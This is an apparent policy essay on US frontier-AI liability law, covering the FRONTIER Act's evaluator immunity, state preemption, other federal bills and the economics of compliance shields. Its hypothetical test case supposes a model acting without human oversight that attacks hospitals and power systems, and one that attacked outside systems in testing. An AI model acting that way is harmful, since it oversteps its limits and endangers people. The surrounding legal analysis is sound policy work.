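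The first request would help a developer whose customer used a model to commit a crime, although it is unclear whether an award of damages counts as a penalty. It would not help a developer whose model caused harm without anyone's instructions. The second request could threaten a law like the ARCH Act, which attaches strict liability to development itself. The framework's recommendations do not include a regulatory compliance defence, and they have no legal force until Congress enacts them.

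### Licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 in July 2026. It grew out of a broader 269-page draft from June, which Roll Call (2026) reports would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) imposes duties that increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report serious safety incidents. Developers that exceed certain revenue and spending thresholds must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must also hire an independent verification organisation.

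These organisations need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, they must show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain their methods. The developer must give its evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the evaluator reports on whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

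If the evaluator recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

Under the bill, an evaluator's report neither authorises nor blocks a release. The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire an evaluator or withholds records. It does not expressly penalise one that ignores a recommended correction, though later regulations might. A developer therefore could not use the report as Monsanto used its approved label in *Durnell*.

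The report might help the developer argue that its activity is not abnormally dangerous. In states that still apply all six factors of the *Restatement (Second)*, courts weigh an activity's danger against its value to the community, and the evaluator has answered a similar question. But an evaluator could find that the value outweighs the danger while accepting that a serious risk remained, and that risk would support strict liability under the other factors.

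### Immunity for evaluators

Section 5(q) makes a licensed evaluator immune under federal and state law from all claims for loss resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. Developers do not get this immunity, and neither do the annual compliance auditors unless they also hold an evaluator's licence. Subcontractors take on the evaluator's duties, but the bill does not clearly give them the immunity.

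The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition from the PREP Act, a 2005 law on vaccines and emergency medicine. Under that definition, the victim must prove that the defendant acted:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit

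All three conditions must hold, and the PREP Act specifies that the standard is harder to meet than recklessness. The FRONTIER Act also requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, under which the victim needs to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

Even a victim with such evidence may lose, because an evaluator that acted consistently with its obligations under section 5 and all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations has not committed wilful misconduct "as a matter of law". This is a broad regulatory compliance defence. In *Silkwood*, Judge Theis told the jury to give compliance less weight if the company knew that a rule would not achieve its purpose. The bill contains no such qualification, so an evaluator could follow official guidance that it knew to be inadequate and remain protected.

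People who lose only property cannot use the exception. If an evaluator deliberately hid test results and the model then destroyed a power station, the station's owner could not sue the evaluator. Section 5(o) forbids evaluators from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the section's civil penalties apply only to developers. Apart from any prosecution under general criminal law, the main sanction for a dishonest evaluator would be losing its licence.

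The immunity also depends on the size of the accident. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. If 40 people die and the property damage is under $1 billion, the victims can sue the evaluator for ordinary carelessness, but if 60 die they cannot. The definition also covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, so at trial the evaluator would argue that it could have foreseen the accident, and the victims would argue that it could not. Victims who won that argument would struggle to show that the evaluator had been careless.

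Without a limit on liability, few qualified organisations might apply for licences, because an evaluator earns a fee and could not pay for a disaster costing billions. This is a good reason to cap evaluators' liability or protect them for honest mistakes, but it does not justify protecting them from a property owner who can prove that the evaluator lied. The developer also chooses and pays its evaluator, which is a reason to keep some risk of a lawsuit, even though the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest.

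### How the PREP Act differs

The PREP Act protects companies that make and distribute medical products for public health emergencies, such as Covid-19 vaccines, and the people who plan programmes and administer the products. The FRONTIER Act copies much of the PREP Act's procedure. Victims must sue in federal court, and they cannot demand documents until the defendant has had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge has ruled on any such request. This is a serious obstacle when the claim depends on what an evaluator knew, because much of the evidence will be in its files.

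PREP Act immunity applies only when the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration specifying the products and period covered, whereas an AI evaluator would get immunity automatically with its licence under the FRONTIER Act. The PREP Act also protects vaccine manufacturers, whose position resembles that of AI developers, but the FRONTIER Act would protect only evaluators.

Under the PREP Act, following official guidance also protects people who plan programmes or administer products, but only if the authorities learned of a relevant serious injury within seven days of the defendant discovering it. The FRONTIER Act's compliance defence does not depend on reporting an injury, though evaluators have other reporting duties.

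The PREP Act also created a federal programme to compensate people seriously injured by a covered product. Its benefits are limited, and many claimants fail to prove that the product caused their illness, but claimants do not have to prove fault. The FRONTIER Act removes most claims against evaluators and offers no compensation in return.

### Which state laws section 9 displaces

Section 9(b) prohibits states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the provision targets.

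The bill does not define "new". If the word means obligations that states adopt after the federal Act, all three laws might survive, contrary to the sponsors' aim. A court would probably read it to mean duties that states add to the federal ones, but the text should make this clear. Even then, some state duties could survive. Illinois, for example, requires developers to follow their safety frameworks as well as publish them, and a duty to follow a framework is not clearly a duty of disclosure, audit or reporting.

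Damages claims fall outside the three areas, so a state could still require a developer to pay for harm under the common law or a statute like the ARCH Act.

A developer might point to section 9(c), which preserves "generally applicable" state laws that "do not target" AI developers. This clause would not protect the ARCH Act, which applies only to frontier developers. But the Act needs that protection only if section 9(b) blocks it, and a duty to compensate victims does not require any disclosure, audit or report. The developer would have to argue that by preserving general laws Congress meant to displace every law aimed at developers. That argument is weak because section 9(c) is only a rule for interpreting the prohibition in section 9(b).

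The details of a state statute could change this result. If a state made developers strictly liable only if they had failed to publish their test results, a court following the reasoning in *Riegel* might treat that as a disclosure requirement enforced through damages. An ordinary failure-to-warn claim would be safer because it rests on general tort law. California's SB 813 would probably also survive because its verification system is voluntary.

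The developer could also argue that the bill impliedly preempts strict liability, on the ground that Congress chose a balance between AI's benefits and risks that strict liability would upset. The bill gives this argument little support, because it lists what states may not do and gives express immunity only to evaluators. Congress could remove the doubt with a savings clause for damages claims, including claims under statutes that apply only to AI developers.

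A state duty could also disappear before the federal one began, because Section 9 has no delayed starting date but large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. During that gap, victims who must prove negligence could not point to a breach of either duty. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

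### The November rewrite

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

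*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add duties covering AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup mentions no change to the evaluators' immunity.

The rewrite would matter more for state safety rules than for damages claims, which the July version already left alone. It would, however, weaken any argument that Congress wanted to stop states from being stricter. It would still be hard to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require more frequent audits but accept auditors who are less independent, and developers and state officials would disagree about the overall effect.

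Technology companies want a single national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow, but a federal floor would not give them one. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for these companies, said at a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach". At the same panel, EPIC's Alan Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which could produce a common standard without broad preemption.

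If both houses do not pass H.R. 9925 before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The new bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has repeatedly rejected proposals for further AI regulation.

### Other federal bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 is the closest federal equivalent of Illinois's rejected SB 3444. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors their products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, the developer would have to publish specified information about the model and tell professionals about its known limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would also not cover harm from a model that attacked a hospital on its own, because that harm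 would not result from a professional's use of the product.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI developers easier to sue by creating a federal product liability claim. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products as grounds for a claim. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict. State strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities should therefore survive, since a company can be liable under both that doctrine and the federal claim.

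Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would give developers a duty of care and let victims bring product liability claims over defective AI systems, but it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A developer could use compliance with federal rules as evidence that it had met the duty of care.

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay when faulty products cause harm, as other manufacturers do. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the next day, is narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Because this liability depends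 on fault, a developer could defeat a claim with evidence that it had followed good safety rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

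Blumenthal's description is legally accurate. Congress did not enact the accord, no agency issued it as a regulation, and it sets no penalty for breach. A company that keeps its promises under the accord is therefore not complying with a legal requirement. Because the accord is not federal law, it cannot displace state claims. It also cannot support the public-duty exception, because the companies may withdraw.

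The promises could still matter as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case. A company that falsely said it was keeping them might also face a claim for deceiving the public.

### The test case

Suppose the July version of the FRONTIER Act is in force and the developer in the test case is large enough to need a licensed evaluator. The evaluator reports that the developer's precautions are adequate, and the model later disables the hospitals and power systems.

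The developer owes the full amount. It has no immunity, section 9 does not displace the strict liability claim, and the favourable report does not defeat it. If the evaluator had instead warned of an imminent risk and the Secretary had decided not to act, the developer would still be liable. The families would probably have no claim against the government, because the discretionary function exception would protect the Secretary's decision.

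The evaluator is probably immune, because the accident killed more than 50 people and a model acting without human oversight carried out what amounts to a cyberattack. Neither the families nor the property owners could recover damages from the evaluator, even if it carelessly left out a test that would have revealed the danger. The immunity covers "all claims for loss", so the developer probably could not make the evaluator contribute to the damages either.

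If the evaluator knew that the model had attacked outside systems in tests and hid the results, it would have broken section 5(o) and could not rely on compliance as a defence. The families would still have to prove that the evaluator committed wilful misconduct and that an honest report would have prevented the deaths, perhaps because the Secretary would have suspended the model. Even if they proved both, the owners of the $1.5 billion of damaged property would have no claim against the evaluator.

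The immunity matters most if the developer is bankrupt, since the victims would have nobody else to sue. It also matters in a state that does not treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. The families there would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the evaluator's reports might be their best evidence. The bill exempts reports held by the Under Secretary from public records requests, but it does not prevent the families from getting them from the developer through the court.

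## Should approval or compliance protect frontier AI developers?

Legislators could give developers the protection that the FRONTIER Act offers only to evaluators. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether federal approval should protect drug companies, and much of the AI debate repeats their arguments.

### The case for a shield

The argument for protecting a company that followed the rules has four premises:

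- An expert agency has weighed the product's benefits against its risks and required suitable precautions.
- Damages on top of those rules make a useful product more expensive without making it safer.
- Juries would weigh the benefits and risks less well than the agency.
- Protection gives companies a reason to obey the rules and to tell the agency what they know.

Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues (1994), in *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation*, concluded that tort liability is generally inappropriate when a drug manufacturer has complied with the federal drug statute. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, supported a similar view with an economic model in which patients underestimate a drug's dangers. Liability helps by encouraging the company to invest in safety and by raising the drug's price so that patients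 do not overuse it. But the FDA already requires a minimum level of safety and informs patients about the risks. If that minimum is at least as high as the level the company would choose to avoid damages, liability adds nothing to safety and works like a tax on medicine.

The model depends on that condition, which is plausible for medicines. A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials, the last with more than 1,000 patients, and the FDA then approves it for particular diseases. No American agency has comparable control over frontier AI models, and a general-purpose model has no short list of uses that an agency could test and approve. Philipson and colleagues also limit their argument to activities that the agency oversees, and exclude cases of fraud.

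### When the developer knows more than the regulator

An example shows what happens when the required minimum is too low. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, for an expected harm of $100 million. The regulator requires a $10 million safety measure that cuts the chance to 4% and the expected harm to $40 million. The developer knows of a further measure that nobody else has thought of. It costs $5 million and would cut the chance to 2% and the expected harm to $20 million.

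The table shows the developer's expected costs under strict liability, including safety measures and damages. A developer that omits the required measure does not qualify for the shield.

| Measures adopted | No shield | Shield | No shield, but the developer can pay at most $10 million in damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| Required measure only | $50 million | $10 million | $10.4 million |
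| Both | $35 million | $15 million | $15.2 million |

Without a shield, the developer adopts both measures because that costs it least. With a shield, it adopts only the required one, since the further measure would cost $5 million and save it nothing. The expected harm is then $40 million instead of $20 million, and the victims bear all of it.

The result changes if the developer could pay only $10 million after an accident. Its expected damages are then at most $1 million, so liability gives it no reason to adopt either measure. A regulator can still force it to adopt the required measure, but it will not adopt the further one with or without a shield. On these figures, liability alone would make the required measure worthwhile only if the developer could pay at least about $167 million, and the further measure only if it could pay at least $250 million.

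Replacing strict liability with negligence would not necessarily solve the problem. A careful developer would adopt the further measure, but victims would have to prove this, and they may never learn that the measure existed. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) made a similar objection to a bill that penalised developers for failing to take specified precautions. He argued that it is extremely hard to prove a safety plan inadequate if nobody has yet thought of a better one.

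### Why economists usually recommend both rules and liability

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) analyses this problem more generally. In his model, each company knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the average and must set one standard for everybody, so the standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Liability makes companies adjust their precautions to their own risks, but it works poorly if they cannot pay for the harm or if victims might not sue.

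Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is generally best, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing. In his numerical example, companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard required each company to spend about $86 on precautions. Adding liability lowered the best standard to $70 when companies had $80,000 in assets and faced a 90% chance of being sued, because liability made most of them spend more than that anyway. When they had only $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, liability made no difference and the best standard stayed at $86.

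This result is awkward for anyone who wants to give developers immunity in exchange for strict rules, because if liability is reducing the risk, a legislature that abolishes it has to make the rules stricter to compensate. SB 3444 instead offered immunity in return for a plan whose standards the developer set itself.

In the basic form of Shavell's model, liability never makes companies take too much care, and the model leaves out the possibility that liability drives a useful product off the market. The model therefore supports liability as a way to encourage precautions, but it cannot be used to rebut the claim that liability deters too much.

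### When liability deters too much

Ramakrishnan makes the better version of that claim. A developer cannot charge for every benefit its model provides, but strict liability would make it pay for the harm. If a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases, it seems wrong to make the developer pay for every theft that follows. Fear of liability could lead developers to withhold useful abilities.

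Suppose the model in the numerical example would earn the developer $30 million before the cost of safety measures and damages, and give other people $60 million of benefits they do not pay for. Under strict liability the developer's lowest cost is $35 million, so it would not release the model. Society would lose a model worth $90 million that could be made reasonably safe for $15 million, with $20 million of expected harm remaining. With the shield, the developer would release the model and make $20 million, but it would not take the further safety measure.

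In this case, the shield is better than having no model. A government payment of slightly more than $5 million would be better still, because the developer would release the model, adopt both measures and compensate any victims. Justice Linde made a similar point to the Oregon grass growers. But officials would have to estimate benefits that are hard to measure, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate them.

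Weil argues that a model that creates more value than harm should be profitable even if the developer pays for the harm, but this is true only if the developer can collect enough of the value.

### Judgment, capture and disclosure

The argument about juries is strongest in negligence and product defect cases, where jurors must decide what the company should have done. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the FDA is better placed to weigh a drug's benefits and risks than state courts, which may consider only liability to the patients before them. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) similarly warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in unintended ways.

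Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity avoids much of this difficulty. The judge must still assess the danger when classifying the activity, but the jury does not have to decide whether the training or safeguards were good enough. It decides who caused the harm and how much compensation to award, as in other accident cases.

Regulators can also make poor judgments. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that developers know more than officials, that rules may not keep up with the technology, and that companies can influence a central agency more easily than courts across many states. They concede that a well-funded industry can influence tort law too, usually by lobbying legislatures.

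A shield gives developers more to gain from influencing the rules. Suppose the developer in the example persuaded the regulator to drop the required measure. Without a shield, it would still adopt both measures to avoid damages, so it would save nothing. With a shield, it would adopt neither and save $10 million, and the expected harm would return to $100 million.

AI rules also become outdated quickly. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed AI regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. A safety standard from 2024 could have been reasonable then and inadequate two years later, but a liability shield would have kept protecting developers that met the standard until somebody changed it.

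The most interesting argument for a shield concerns disclosure. Ramakrishnan thinks liability discourages developers from investigating the harm their models may cause and from telling anyone about it. This is particularly worrying because governments and independent researchers depend heavily on developers for information about new risks.

A liability shield helps only if it depends on disclosure. A developer that only has to publish a plan and follow it still gains little by looking for new dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider higher damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or to hire independent evaluators. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to document risks, or using strict liability for some risks, so that a record of a known danger no longer decides the case. Neither approach requires immunity, although Ramakrishnan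 doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem.

Protection also gives little reward to the developers that most need a reason to comply. In the example, the shield saves $40 million in expected damages for a developer that can pay in full, which already had a good reason to take precautions. It saves only $400,000 for a developer that can pay at most $10 million.

### Evidence from medicines

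The best evidence for a liability shield comes from childhood vaccines. In 1988 a federal programme sharply reduced manufacturers' liability and began compensating injured people from a tax on vaccines. Philipson and colleagues found that prices had risen quickly as lawsuits increased, then fell after the programme began, and they found no evidence that vaccines became less safe. They also cite an estimate by Manning that liability had accounted for up to 90% of the price of the diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine.

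This supports the claim that liability can raise prices substantially, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The FDA continued to regulate vaccines closely, and serious side effects are rare, so a small change in safety would be hard to detect. The programme also paid victims, so it is not evidence for a shield that leaves them without compensation.

Vaccines may also have been an unusual case. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* reports that nearly all plausible examples of liability raising drug prices or reducing availability date from before 1990. It concludes that nobody can determine whether the social benefits of drug liability exceed its costs.

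Michigan adopted a much broader shield for medicines in 1995 and repealed it in 2023. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, the law did not treat a drug as defective if the FDA had approved it and the drug and its label complied with that approval, with some exceptions. Unlike the vaccine programme, the law limited liability without giving patients another source of compensation.

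Michigan's twenty-eight years of immunity are a poor test of whether a shield makes drugs less safe. Companies sell the same drugs across the country, and patients in most other states could still sue, so manufacturers had little reason to take less care because one state barred claims. Even if Michigan's patients suffered no more side effects than Ohio's, legislators could not infer what would happen if every state gave immunity. A single state's AI shield would be equally hard to evaluate, because developers would still face claims elsewhere.

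### Positions on AI

Weil would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm arising from the unpredictable nature of their models, whatever precautions they took. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so following every published standard and industry practice would not be enough. He also supports safety rules and would require developers to carry insurance that increases with the danger of their models, partly because an insurer could refuse to cover a reckless project.

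Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, but wants government officials or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs, because he worries about accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer. A company facing a claim that large might take greater risks while the case was pending, hoping to earn enough to survive. This supports rules that do not depend on the threat of damages, but it does not show that obeying them should excuse a developer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung warned in 2024 that conditional shields could stop safety practices from improving.

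Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is more open to a compromise and describes two in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Developers could accept a regulator like the FDA in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. Alternatively, an industry or standards body could set best practices, and developers that met them would be protected. A company that preferred its own methods could still release its model and rely on insurance. Ball thinks developers who simply defend the status quo are taking the greatest risk, because judges could expand liability without new legislation.

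Ball also sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and business customers. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims. The contracts could compensate outsiders, but outsiders would not take part in the negotiations, so legislators would have to protect their interests. Ball acknowledges that the system would probably not cover catastrophic risks. For those he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or one of his two compromises, with its standards limited to preventing catastrophes.

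Ball's support for immunity is qualified. Ball's (2025) draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, describes tort law as better suited than licensing to a rapidly changing technology. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but its section on lawsuits expressly creates no new defence and no presumption for or against liability.

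The companies also disagree. OpenAI supported the Illinois immunity bill and Anthropic opposed it, then both supported the law that did not affect damages claims. Trade groups have focused on getting a single national standard, which is a separate question because Congress could replace conflicting state safety rules without protecting anyone from damages.

### Partial protection

A legislature that finds both sides partly persuasive could choose something between full liability and immunity.

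The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on what the court presumes. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, like the one briefly included in California's SB 813, would not affect strict liability. A presumption that the developer is not liable at all would matter much more, and the statute would have to specify how victims could defeat it.

One possibility is to let victims prove that the developer knew of a worthwhile precaution and left it out. In the numerical example, the developer would then adopt the further measure if it thought victims had more than a one in eight chance of proving this after an accident. Access to internal records and whistleblower protection would therefore matter as much as the presumption itself. But victims could not prove such knowledge if the developer had avoided looking for better precautions, so the rule would also need to penalise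 deliberate ignorance.

Protecting developers only from punitive damages would leave victims' compensation intact. In the example, a developer able to pay in full would still adopt both measures. This rule would also be close to existing law, since courts already treat compliance as evidence against awarding punitive damages.

Weil, however, wants to use punitive damages for a different purpose. He argues that a developer has too little reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. If a smaller accident suggests that a much larger one was likely, he would let the court award punitive damages based on the larger risk. A complete bar on punitive damages would prevent this. A better rule might protect only developers that complied and told the regulator about the danger. Judge Theis's instruction on punitive damages in *Silkwood* took a similar approach.

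If the shield covered only risks the regulator had examined, an agency would have weighed the risk in every case where the shield applied. To qualify, a developer would have to disclose the particular danger and every precaution it knew of, and the agency would have to decide which precautions to require. In the example, the agency would learn about the further measure and could make it compulsory.

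The developer might still conceal the measure to save $5 million, so the incentive again depends on the chance of discovery. Agencies would also need enough staff to make real decisions, or the defence would rest on the kind of rubber stamp that Justice Brennan worried about in *Boyle*. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would establish only that the risk was worth taking, and the victims would still bear the losses from an activity that benefited other people.

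Combining a shield with a compensation fund can deal with that last objection, and the fund can pay victims even if the developer is bankrupt. The vaccine programme is the obvious model. Its tax raised money from everyone who used vaccines, much as the Iowa judges expected a railway to spread the cost of accidents through its rates.

The design of the levy determines whether developers have any reason to exceed the rules. If the developer in the example paid a flat $40 million, the further measure would cost it $5 million and save nothing. If the levy fell to $20 million for developers that proved they had adopted the measure, the developer would adopt it and reveal it to the fund. Other developers could then use it too. This would be an advantage over ordinary liability, which gives a developer no particular reason to share what it knows.

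But a fund would be much harder to run for AI than for vaccines. Doctors give vaccines to millions of people, so officials can estimate how many injuries to expect each year. Nobody has comparable figures for accidents involving frontier models, and one disaster could empty the fund. The government would probably have to guarantee the fund, as it supplemented private insurance under the Price-Anderson Act. Payments would also have to cover victims' losses, which the radiation programme's fixed sums often do not.

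### The test case

In the test case, a presumption of reasonable care or protection from punitive damages would not affect the families' compensation, because they do not have to prove carelessness, and compensation is separate from punitive damages. A presumption that the developer is not liable at all would probably defeat their claim, because they have no evidence that the developer knew of a better precaution.

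A shield limited to risks that the regulator had examined would work like the narrow permit rule modelled on the Superfund statute. The agency's general evaluation would not qualify the developer for the shield, so the developer would still owe the full amount.

A compensation fund would pay the families without a trial and could spare them years of litigation. To match what they could recover in court, the fund would need more than $1.5 billion for a single accident. Legislators would therefore have to decide in advance whether developers or taxpayers would cover any shortfall. Otherwise, the families would be in much the same position as the people downwind of the Nevada tests, who waited decades for Congress to act.
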